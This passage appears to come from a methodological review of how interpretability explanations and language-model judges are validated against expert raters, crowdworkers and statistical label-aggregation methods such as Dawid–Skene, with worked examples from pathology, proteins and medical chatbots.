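One sepsis criterion is an age over 65. A claim that a patient is at risk because they are 72 scores 1, while a claim that a patient is at risk because they are 37 may score 0.5, since age is relevant but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. If an explanation contained both claims and a third, irrelevant one, its score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5.

The main check on GPT-4o's scoring used six doctoral students in machine learning rather than experts in the seven fields. Two students per example reviewed a total of 211 scored claims and decided whether each score matched expert judgment. They rated the scoring as 92% accurate, but the kappa for their agreement with each other was only 0.41. The domain experts each reviewed 10 to 20 claims in an interview and largely agreed with the scores, though less so in medicine. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that experts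 should have taken part in the main check and that one expert per field is too few.

The drafting method may also have influenced the lists. Havaldar and colleagues sensibly used a literature search so that no single expert's views would dominate, but experts who edit a plausible draft may keep criteria they would never have written themselves. Asking each expert to write a list before seeing the draft would show how much the draft mattered, as staged unblinding does for a panel.

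### Matching protein features to a database

A database of expert annotations can be more useful than a text because it records where along each protein's chain of amino acids a concept occurs. Researchers can then compare the annotations directly with a feature's activations, without a judge. *InterPLM* did this for SAE features of the protein model ESM-2, using 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. The concepts include binding sites, short motifs and domains (long stretches of the chain with a shared structure or function).

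The researchers converted each feature's activation at each amino acid to a yes or no, using five different thresholds, and compared the results with each concept. Scoring the matches was difficult because many features are much narrower than the annotations. One feature fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires outside the domain in the test proteins, so its precision is 1. But it misses almost every amino acid inside the domain, so its ordinary recall is 0.011 and its F1 would be 0.02.

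The researchers therefore calculated precision per amino acid and recall per domain:

precision = amino acids where the feature fires and the concept is annotated / amino acids where the feature fires

recall = annotated domains in which the feature fires at least once / all annotated domains

The tyrosine recombinase feature fires in all 45 test domains, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1. For each feature and concept, the researchers kept the threshold with the best F1. They counted a match only if the F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins, which guards against chance matches among so many combinations. By this standard, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. SAE features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none of the biological concepts, though hundreds matched individual amino acid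 types.

The adjusted recall does not unfairly penalize narrow features, but a high F1 no longer means that the concept's name is a good explanation. "Tyrosine recombinase domain" gets a perfect score for a feature that responds to only two positions in the domain. The threshold of 0.5 also admits features broader than the concept. Three features matched the beta barrel of one family of receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the highest-scoring feature was specific to that family. The other two fired on beta barrels in general.

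When a feature fires where Swiss-Prot has no annotation, the scoring counts a false positive, but the database may be incomplete. One feature fires on a single position in a motif called the Nudix box. It fired strongly on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such motif, but InterPro, a separate database, did. InterPro also listed a protein-cutting domain that a second feature had fired on and that was missing from Swiss-Prot. A third feature's activations suggested unrecorded binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but nobody has confirmed those sites yet.

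Gaps like these lower the scores of good features. If a feature fired on 100 amino acids that all belonged to the right motif, but the database had annotated only 80 of them, its precision would be 0.80 instead of 1. The researchers were right to look for confirmation in another database. If they had added the missing annotations based only on the activations and then rescored the feature, the evaluation would have been circular, because some of the labels would have come from the network being evaluated.

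### Model judges and two clinicians

Once experts have labelled some items, researchers can measure how a model judge differs from them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* did this for whether a chatbot responds safely to an incomplete message, a question on which clinicians often disagree. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four chatbots respond. To respond safely, a chatbot would notice the gap, ask a question or express uncertainty. Four models judged the responses. Two independent clinicians and the author, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which chatbot had written each one.

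The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses and the more lenient one 70%, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. The four judges accepted between 66% and 84%. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians.

The study then combined the judges' verdicts in several ways and compared each result with the two clinicians.

| Rule for accepting a response | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
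|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 accepts | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 accepts | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 accepts | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four accept | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four accept | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four accept | 0.56 | 0.38 |

No combination of judges did noticeably better than Grok alone. Combining judges cancels errors in opposite directions, but these judges mostly erred toward acceptance. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 responses that the stricter clinician had rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician had accepted. The stricter clinician also rejected 8 of the 31 responses that all four judges accepted.

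With 50 responses, the ranking of the rules is uncertain. Grok's kappa of 0.55, for example, has a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77. The author's audit also found that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts were flawed because they could still be answered after the deletion. These flaws do not seem to explain the leniency, however, because the average gap between the judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 to 29 percentage points on clinical questions with important information missing.

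The judge in the psychologists' study was also lenient, accepting twice as many features as the panel. Researchers who rely on model judges for specialist material should therefore expect them to accept too much, and should check with experts whether a stricter rule is needed. The judge in MorphoRecoveryBench is a partial exception, since it slightly overrated the best method but not the weaker ones.

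### Where expert references fall short

Time limits how much experts can label. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng et al., 2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 features, and GPT-5 agents wrote a description of each. If three biologists each spent five minutes on every feature, they would need about 4,100 hours in total. Experts can realistically label only a sample, which has to be chosen carefully for the results to generalize to the other features.

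Researchers often save money by using one expert, as for each T-FIX list and for the pathologist's check in MorphoRecoveryBench. This is risky because the result can depend on which expert they choose, as it did with the two clinicians. GPT-5.5 accepted 32 percentage points too many responses by the stricter clinician's standard and 14 points too many by the more lenient one's. Grok was 14 points too lenient by one clinician's standard and 4 points too strict by the other's. A study with only one of the clinicians would not have revealed this disagreement. Having a second expert rate even part of the items would reveal it, although it would not show whether one expert was wrong or both answers were defensible.

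Experts also know the field but not the network, and adding more experts would not change that. T-FIX, by Havaldar and colleagues, distinguishes expert alignment (whether an explanation uses the considerations an expert would use) from faithfulness (whether it describes what the model did). Suppose a network predicts sepsis mainly from glucose levels, which clinicians consider a weak sign. T-FIX would give a low score to an explanation that reports this accurately and a high score to one that invents a textbook rationale.

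MorphoRecoveryBench has the same limitation. One of its weaker methods builds the classifier on similarity scores between image tiles and concepts. The classifier performed well, but its explanations scored 0.11, about the same as random concepts. Lazard and colleagues suggest that the similarity scores activate many spurious concepts, which the classifier can exploit without relying on the correct ones. If so, some of the low-scoring explanations may accurately describe what that classifier uses. The benchmark measures whether explanations recover known tissue patterns, so testing whether they describe the network also requires evidence from the network.

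In the psychologists' study, increasing one feature made the model's answers more conscientious, and the researchers selected it as their conscientiousness feature. But in sentences describing conscientious behaviour, they found that full stops made up 86% of the tokens that activated it most strongly. The feature may well represent the content of the sentence that has just ended, since it fired much less often on matching sentences about careless behaviour. A psychologist could confirm that the answers became more conscientious, but would have no professional basis for predicting that the feature would activate on punctuation.

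For these reasons, researchers should ask experts narrow questions. For example, they can ask a pathologist whether a patch contains a perinuclear halo. Asking whether "perinuclear halo" is a good explanation of the feature would invite the pathologist to guess about the network.

Narrow questions need names for concepts, and a network's features do not always match a field's vocabulary. Lazard and colleagues found that their explanations were often more specific than the reference descriptions, which record only what specialists generally agree on. A correct but unusually detailed claim may therefore count as an error and lower precision. Recall is also limited, because a reference summarises many studies and may list features that never appeared in the slides the network learned from.

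*InterPLM* found the same mismatch in proteins. Three features responded to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a large family of enzymes. One fired on a helix and a strand just before the site's catalytic loop, and the other two fired at different places near it. An annotation that marks the whole site does not distinguish these features, so an explanation of one would seem to fit all three. A biologist who looked at the structures could describe the differences, even without a standard term for each.

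Sometimes biologists already have a name for a pattern that the database doesn't annotate. Another feature responds to a repeating structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which had no Swiss-Prot annotation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the structure in its description, and a structural biologist could check that name against the proteins. If a feature followed a pattern that biologists had never noticed, an expert could still judge whether the activating proteins seemed to share something, but would have no established concept to label them with.

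## Can the truth be estimated from raters who are often wrong?

Experts are scarce, but a crowd worker will label an image for less than half a cent. Statistical methods can combine many unreliable answers into a fairly reliable one, as long as the raters make different mistakes. Raters who all lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, and most of these methods then return the shared mistake with high confidence.

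### A crowd study of image neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare methods that explain neurons in image networks. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activations and the concept labels, a metric that had passed the group's earlier sanity checks. This score requires concept labels for the whole dataset, not only for the images that most activate the neuron. Labelling 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

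Most of that money would go on images that reveal little, because most concepts are rare. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to guess which images contained the concept. They then sampled images in proportion to how much each would contribute to the correlation if the guesses were right. As a safeguard against bad guesses, they mixed in some uniform sampling, p(x):

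q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

Each sampled image x then has weight p(x)/q(x), which cancels out the oversampling. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirteenth as many images.

The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In tests with 180 images per neuron, guided sampling cut the average relative error in the correlation from 0.68 to 0.09 for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that it recognised little better than chance, the error was 0.27 with or without guidance.

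The second saving came from a better way of combining answers. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that the workers got about 23% of their answers wrong. If every rater errs at the same rate, η, and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the concept is present (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

odds after rating = odds before rating × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers)

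At an error rate of 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

For rare concepts, a single rater's "yes" is very weak evidence. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a typical worker says "yes" to 77 of them, but also to 2,277 of the other 9,900, so only about 3% of the worker's "yes" answers are right. The table shows what happens when several raters all say "yes" to the same image.

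| Raters who all say "yes" | Chance the concept is present, independent errors | Chance the concept is present, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 81% | 3% |
| 7 | 98% | 3% |

In the right-hand column, the raters share one misconception and always give the same answer, so every rater after the first adds no information. A much smaller overlap in their errors makes agreement nearly as unreliable. If a lookalike fooled every rater on 5% of the images without the concept, and each rater's total error rate stayed at 23%, three "yes" answers would be right only about 8% of the time.

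### What the crowd could and could not settle

Oikarinen and colleagues tested both techniques with real workers by collecting nine ratings for each of 600 images for 10 neurons and comparing the results with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The combination did far better than either technique alone. In simulations, it matched uniform sampling with majority voting at about a fortieth of the cost.

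The main study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks. For each explanation, three workers rated each of 180 images. This cost $2.16 per explanation and $2,160 in total, compared with an estimated $90,000 without the two techniques. The researchers combined the ratings in several ways, including one that used SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability for each image and another that used 5% for every image. The table gives the average correlation over the two networks.

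| Explanation method | SigLIP starting odds | Flat starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations ranked first no matter how the researchers combined the ratings. They suggest this is because it was the only method designed to explain a neuron's full range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models, focus on the strongest activations and often gave overly specific descriptions.

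The size of the lead is less certain. The winning method used a SigLIP model to write its explanations, and a related SigLIP model supplied the starting odds. With those odds, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.067, but with flat odds it fell to 0.016 and was not statistically significant on either network. These results can't establish whether SigLIP's estimates removed noise, which would raise every method's score, or whether the winning method benefited from sharing SigLIP's mistakes.

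SigLIP could also replace the workers. Used alone, it was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron with flat starting odds, or 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. Researchers who can afford fewer than 100 ratings per neuron would therefore do better to use SigLIP alone. Oikarinen and colleagues still consider human evaluation the gold standard, and human ratings alone did best above about 1,000 per neuron.

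This comparison used ordinary photographs, which SigLIP recognises well. It doesn't show that an image-text model could replace 800 ratings of perinuclear halos, or that 800 lay ratings of halos would be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their techniques reduce the effect of errors but cannot give the workers domain knowledge. A crowd might therefore favour simple descriptions over correct ones that take expertise to recognise. The researchers suggest recruiting experts for specialist neurons.

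### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The formula above needs an error rate, but using a single rate for everyone treats careful and careless raters alike. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates and the right answers together, using only the raters' answers.

The model gives every rater a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_kl is the probability that the rater answers l when the truth is k. For a yes-or-no concept, sensitivity and specificity determine all four entries. The model also has a prevalence π_k for each possible truth k. Its key assumption is that raters' answers are independent given the truth, so knowing that one rater made a mistake on a patch doesn't help predict whether another rater made it too.

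Fitting the model means alternating between two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation. The first step takes the current error rates as correct and calculates the probability T_ik that item i has truth k:

T_ik ∝ π_k × product over raters of θ_k,answer

The second step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates everything else. The new π_k is the average of T_ik over all items. A rater's new θ_kl is the share of items with truth k that the rater labeled l, weighting each item by T_ik. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

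Suppose raters A, B and C label 100 patches for perinuclear halos. A common starting point is the majority vote, which puts halos in 22 patches. Measured against that vote, A and B each detect 20 of the 22 and raise 4 false alarms on the other 78 patches. C detects 16 and raises 20 false alarms.

When A and C label a patch as a halo and B does not, the odds that it is a halo start at 22/78. A's "yes" multiplies them by (20/22)/(4/78), B's "no" by (2/22)/(74/78), and C's "yes" by (16/22)/(20/78). The resulting odds are 1.36, or a probability of 58%. The table shows the same calculation for every combination of answers, and where the probabilities settle after many rounds.

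| Who answers "halo" | Patches | Majority vote | Chance of a halo, first round | Chance of a halo, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | Halo | 99.6% | 99% |
| A and B | 6 | Halo | 97% | 95% |
| C and one of the others | 4 | Halo | 58% | 25% |
| Only A or only B | 8 | No halo | 15% | 6% |
| Only C | 20 | No halo | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Nobody | 50 | No halo | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The method rejects four of the majority's halos because it gives little weight to C's support. Its final estimates are a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.93 for A and B, and 0.68 and 0.71 for C. It identified C as unreliable without being given any correct answers, based on how often C disagreed with the other two.

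### When the method finds the truth

For yes-or-no labels, the method needs at least three raters because two provide fewer independent frequencies than there are unknowns. Two raters can produce four combinations of answers, but only three of the frequencies are independent because all four must add up to 1. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per rater). With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns, which is enough if each answer is correct for some items, all three raters do better or worse than guessing, and their errors are independent.

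Even then, the model fits the data equally well if the labels "halo" and "no halo" are swapped and every rater becomes worse than chance. Researchers rule this out by assuming that most raters are right more often than wrong. The model also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on easy and hard items, and that every item has a single right answer, though an ambiguous patch may not have one.

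Medical researchers use the same idea in latent class analysis, which treats each patient's true class (sick or healthy) as latent, or unobserved. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests when some or all patients lack a definitive diagnosis. Some of the latent class models it describes use only the test results, while Bayesian versions add outside information, such as expert opinion or earlier estimates of a test's accuracy.

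Many of these models drop the assumption of independent errors and instead specify how the tests' results depend on one another. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different kinds of dependence all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities for the same tests. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the estimated error rates are right.

### How a shared misconception fools the model

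The same problem appears in the example with A, B and C. Suppose C is a pathologist who labels every patch correctly, and A and B are lay raters with similar misconceptions. Then the patches contain 36 halos, and A and B each find only 14 of them. Each also raises 10 false alarms, 6 of which fall on the same patches. Both this account and the Dawid–Skene account, in which C is the worst rater, reproduce the 100 sets of answers exactly. Dawid–Skene produces the second account because it assumes that raters err independently, so it treats A and B's shared mistakes as separate confirmations of the truth.

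Each additional lay rater would join the majority against the pathologist. Replacing the pathologist with another lay rater would remove the only source of the right answer. Suppose that, of 1,000 patches, 100 have perinuclear halos, 200 have other pale gaps beside a nucleus and 700 have neither. Three lay raters cannot tell the two kinds of gap apart. Each independently answers "halo" for 90% of the pale gaps of either kind and for 5% of the remaining patches.

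| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches with a halo | 30% | 10% |
| Each rater's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Each rater's specificity | 95% | 76% |
| Chance of a halo when all three say "halo" | 99.96% | 33% |

The model has correctly recovered a hidden category, but that category is "pale gap", not "perinuclear halo". Among patches with a pale gap, the raters' remaining slips are independent, so nothing in the data looks wrong. Twenty more raters of the same kind would identify the pale gaps almost perfectly, and two thirds of those would still not be halos. Extra raters would help if the false alarms came from carelessness, because different raters' lapses of attention rarely fall on the same patch.

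### Methods for judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges often share errors as well, and several methods from 2026 try to account for this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that adding more judges doesn't always fix the problem. In one of their constructions, judges scatter their votes on negative items and agree strongly on positive ones, sometimes on "yes" and sometimes on "no". Every judge does better than chance, but a method that assumes independence labels items with a near-unanimous "no" as negative, so it keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong. A rule that uses the strength of the agreement, regardless of whether the judges agree on "yes" or "no", approaches perfect accuracy as the number of judges grows.

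Their own method adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. If these links are the same for positive and negative items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the links. If the links differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs agree. The method outperformed the older ones on three real tasks with six language models as judges. But the rule that scores perfectly in the proof is matched to the true pattern of dependence, which a researcher with unlabelled votes has to estimate.

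Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. They start from Θ, the inverse of the matrix that records how the judges' scores vary together, and split it into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S is sparse (mostly zeros) and captures direct links between particular judges. L captures a few hidden factors that influence many judges. One of these factors should be the true quality of the item, and the rest are shared biases. On 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

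The split doesn't show which factor is quality. By default, CARE selects the one behind the strongest shared variation, on the assumption that judges respond to quality more than to any common bias. This is plausible for judges of ordinary writing. Among lay raters of tissue, however, the strongest shared factor would be the pale gaps, and CARE would treat it as quality. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest either choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly or using a small set of items that humans have rated. The first method would also select the pale gaps. The second could work if the human raters know what a halo is and at least some of the judges respond to the difference, because without such judges the scores would contain no halo factor.

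Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addresses a different weakness of Dawid–Skene, its appetite for data. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. AGORA uses the order of the ratings to manage with five numbers per judge. One, α, measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the item's underlying quality, θ, and the other four are thresholds, β_k, that reflect how lenient the judge is:

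probability of a rating of at least k = σ(α·θ − β_k)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A judge's influence on the final score grows with α², so a judge who rates at random has almost none. AGORA also estimates how qualities such as coherence and relevance are correlated, and uses ratings of one to improve its estimate of the other.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five language models and compared the combined scores with human ratings on three benchmarks. The table gives the Spearman correlations for two of the benchmarks, SummEval and Topical-Chat (360 chatbot responses).

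| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all items | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| CARE | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.709 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 |

AGORA led on both, but by small margins. With only 50 items, neither Dawid–Skene nor CARE beat a simple average, so a researcher with a small set of ratings gains little from either.

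AGORA still assumes that the judges' ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed. It beat the average even when a panel included two models from the same family, which might share errors. But Ahn notes that the combined score inherits any bias that all the judges share, and recommends against using it to replace human evaluation when the stakes are high. If only one judge understood pathology, it would also receive a low α, because its ratings would follow the panel's common opinion poorly.

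Another approach is to keep the panel's verdict and estimate how far to trust it. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compute a risk score for each item from three warning signs: a panel that doesn't clearly favour either answer, a judge whose confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, and verdicts that change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the error rate was 14.7% on the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% on the half selected by the best existing measure of uncertainty.

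The score caught some mistakes on which the judges agreed. In one case, the panel unanimously chose the wrong chatbot answer, and the score flagged the item because the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers. This works for errors that come from unstable judgments. But raters who are sure that every pale gap is a halo will say so however the question is ordered or worded, so their verdicts would get low risk scores. Ba and colleagues say that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share systematic errors.

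### When only a minority knows the answer

All the methods so far use only the raters' answers, so a small group of knowledgeable raters usually loses to a large group that shares a mistake. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way around this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

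Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. With invented numbers, suppose 65% of people say yes and 35% say no. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and predict 90% yes answers. Those who say no realise that the mistake is common, and predict 75%. The average prediction is about 85% yes and 15% no. More people said no than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one.

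The method assumes that people know roughly how the votes would divide in each of two possible worlds, but are unsure which world they live in. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95% would say yes, but because it isn't, 65% do. Each person predicts an average of these two figures, weighted by how likely they think each world is, so the average prediction falls between 65% and 95%. That is higher than the actual "yes" vote of 65%, which means people underestimate the support for "no". The average prediction will underestimate support for the right answer as long as an answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false.

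Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and it made fewer errors overall than majority voting. It is attractive for specialist features because a researcher wouldn't have to know in advance which raters were the experts. Suppose 80 lay raters and 20 pathologists judge a patch with a pale gap that isn't a halo. The lay raters all say "halo" and expect 95% of the group to agree. The pathologists all say "no halo", but they know how convincing the gap looks and predict that 80% will say "halo". The average prediction for "halo" is 92%, but only 80% of the group say it, so the method correctly chooses "no halo".

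However, the method depends on lay raters predicting one another's answers sensibly. Most Americans have some idea of what others believe about Philadelphia, but a person who has never seen a tissue slide has little idea of how strangers will label one, and may predict something close to an even split. Suppose the 80 lay raters predicted that only 60% of the group would answer "halo", while the pathologists still predicted 80%. The average prediction would be 64%, so the actual 80% would make "halo" surprisingly popular, and the method would choose the wrong answer even though a fifth of the group knew the right one. If the group included no pathologists, there would be no informed minority for the method to find.

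## When raters disagree, must one of them be wrong?

Two careful raters who know the subject can disagree without either being wrong, because some items permit more than one answer. Other disagreements involve a mistake. A rater may slip, for instance by pressing the wrong key, or may lack the knowledge the question requires.

Suppose three raters decide whether each of three patches of cervical tissue contains a perinuclear halo. On every patch, two answer "halo" and one answers "no halo".

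| What the patch shows | Why the raters disagree | Is the majority right? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear ring around the whole nucleus | Slip: the dissenter pressed the wrong key | Yes | Asking the dissenter again |
| A gap left by tissue shrinkage | Missing knowledge: two lay raters mistake the gap for a halo, and the dissenter is a pathologist | No | Answers from people who can recognise a halo |
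| A clear zone around half of the nucleus | More than one defensible answer: the definition doesn't state how complete the zone must be | Both answers are defensible | A more exact definition, or a record of both answers |

On each patch, the average is 0.67 for "halo" and the majority vote is "halo". Both figures depend only on how many raters chose each answer, so they are the same for all three causes of disagreement. A judge that answered "no halo" on every patch would lose the same credit each time, although it would be wrong about the full ring, right about the shrinkage gap and defensible on the half ring. Models such as Dawid–Skene weight raters unequally but still assume one right answer per item.

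Researchers use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where an item has more than one defensible rating. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two sources of it. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out context that the rater needs. For example, the edge of a patch may cut through a nucleus and hide half of the surrounding zone, in which case a wider view of the slide could settle the rating. A task is vague if the concept itself is poorly defined, as with the half ring, where a wider view could not settle the rating.

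### Forced choices and response sets

Most validation studies use forced choice, in which raters pick one answer even if they consider several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking for a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

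An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a model of how forced-choice ratings arise. For one item, θ* lists the share of raters who would hold each response set if they worked carefully. Slips change some of these sets, at rates given by a matrix E. Raters then pick one answer from their set, with probabilities given by a matrix F. The share of raters who pick each answer, O, is therefore

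O = F(E·θ*)

A researcher who uses forced choice sees only O, the distribution of answers that raters pick. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, researchers can recover θ*, the distribution of raters' response sets, from O only when the task offers a separate answer for every possible response set. An ordinary yes-or-no question doesn't meet this condition, because it offers two answers for three response sets (yes, no, or both).

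Suppose two panels of ten pathologists look at the half ring. Each member of one panel, the divided panel, accepts only one answer. Most members of the other, the flexible panel, would accept either, and half of them pick "halo" when they have to choose.

| | Divided panel | Flexible panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "halo" | 6 | 2 |
| Accept only "no halo" | 4 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 8 |
| Pick "halo" when forced to choose | 6 | 6 |
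| Pick "no halo" when forced to choose | 4 | 4 |

Any statistic based on the forced choices is the same for both panels. But if a judge answers "no halo", six members of the divided panel would call that wrong, compared with two members of the flexible panel.

We could distinguish the panels if we also knew β, which Guerdan and colleagues use for the chance that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. It is 0 for the divided panel and 1 for the flexible panel. The share of raters who accept "halo" is 0.6 + 0.4β, which is 60% for the divided panel and 100% for the flexible panel.

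### How forced choice affects the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this matters on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as candidate judges. They selected judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well those judges performed their intended tasks, such as deciding which chatbot outputs to block. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The paper's first version reported 34%, based on five models and a single dataset of comments rated for toxicity.

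Both percentages are worst cases. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, using a range of β values taken from models that had answered every question in both formats. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of votes instead of the majority, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. How much forced choice harms a real study therefore depends on how often its raters would have accepted the answer they didn't pick.

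In the simulations, just 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate the link between the two formats, and judges selected with that estimate were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets.

However, the model has no separate term for missing knowledge. It defines an error as an answer that differs from what the rater would consistently say when working carefully. A lay rater who carefully and consistently labels shrinkage gaps as halos makes no error by that definition, so the misconception becomes part of θ*, along with the pathologists' defensible readings. Response sets show which answers raters accept, but a researcher needs other evidence that the raters know the subject.

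### Three examiners and 26 models

Qualified people can disagree because of a gap in the rules they apply. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three trained Thai bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers on a scale of 0 to 10. Every rater had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

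The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and graded scores. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three models chosen in advance. With only 15 answers, the confidence intervals are wide, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models.

Most of the gap came from three answers to one question. Without them, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. In all three, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if the reasoning is good, but no rule covers a missing citation.

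| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | The three chosen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |

Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these answers, which the researchers count as leaning towards B and C. That count depends on the cut-off, since three more models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Some of the 22 also gave compromise scores that no examiner had given. Still, 16 of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, and no model gave A's low marks to all three answers.

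Legal skill did not bring models closer to A's view. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, scoring from 8 to 20 out of 30. As graders, seven of them were closer to the majority than to A, and one fell between the two.

A researcher who picks the judge that agrees best with such a panel will therefore tend to pick one that scores as the majority does. On the three contested answers, a judge that copied A would differ from the examiners' average by 3.7 points per answer, and one that copied B would differ by 1.6. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would differ by only 0.2, although no examiner gave any of them a 5.

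The evidence for this split comes from three people who graded three answers to one question without first discussing their standards. It shows that a panel of models can agree closely and still miss a defensible reading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Scoring contested items separately

A single overall score can hide how well a judge does on items where experts agree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping items by the level of expert agreement and scoring each group separately. The probability that another expert matches the majority answer on an item should equal the share of experts who chose it. When experts split three to two, the expected accuracy is only 60%, while a coin toss would get 50%.

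A test on 500 chest X-rays used the majority answer of five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists had an average accuracy of 0.95 on findings where the five agreed and 0.63 where the five split three to two. The choice of items could even change whether people or models scored higher. For identifying medical devices, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 where the five agreed, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the split cases it fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76.

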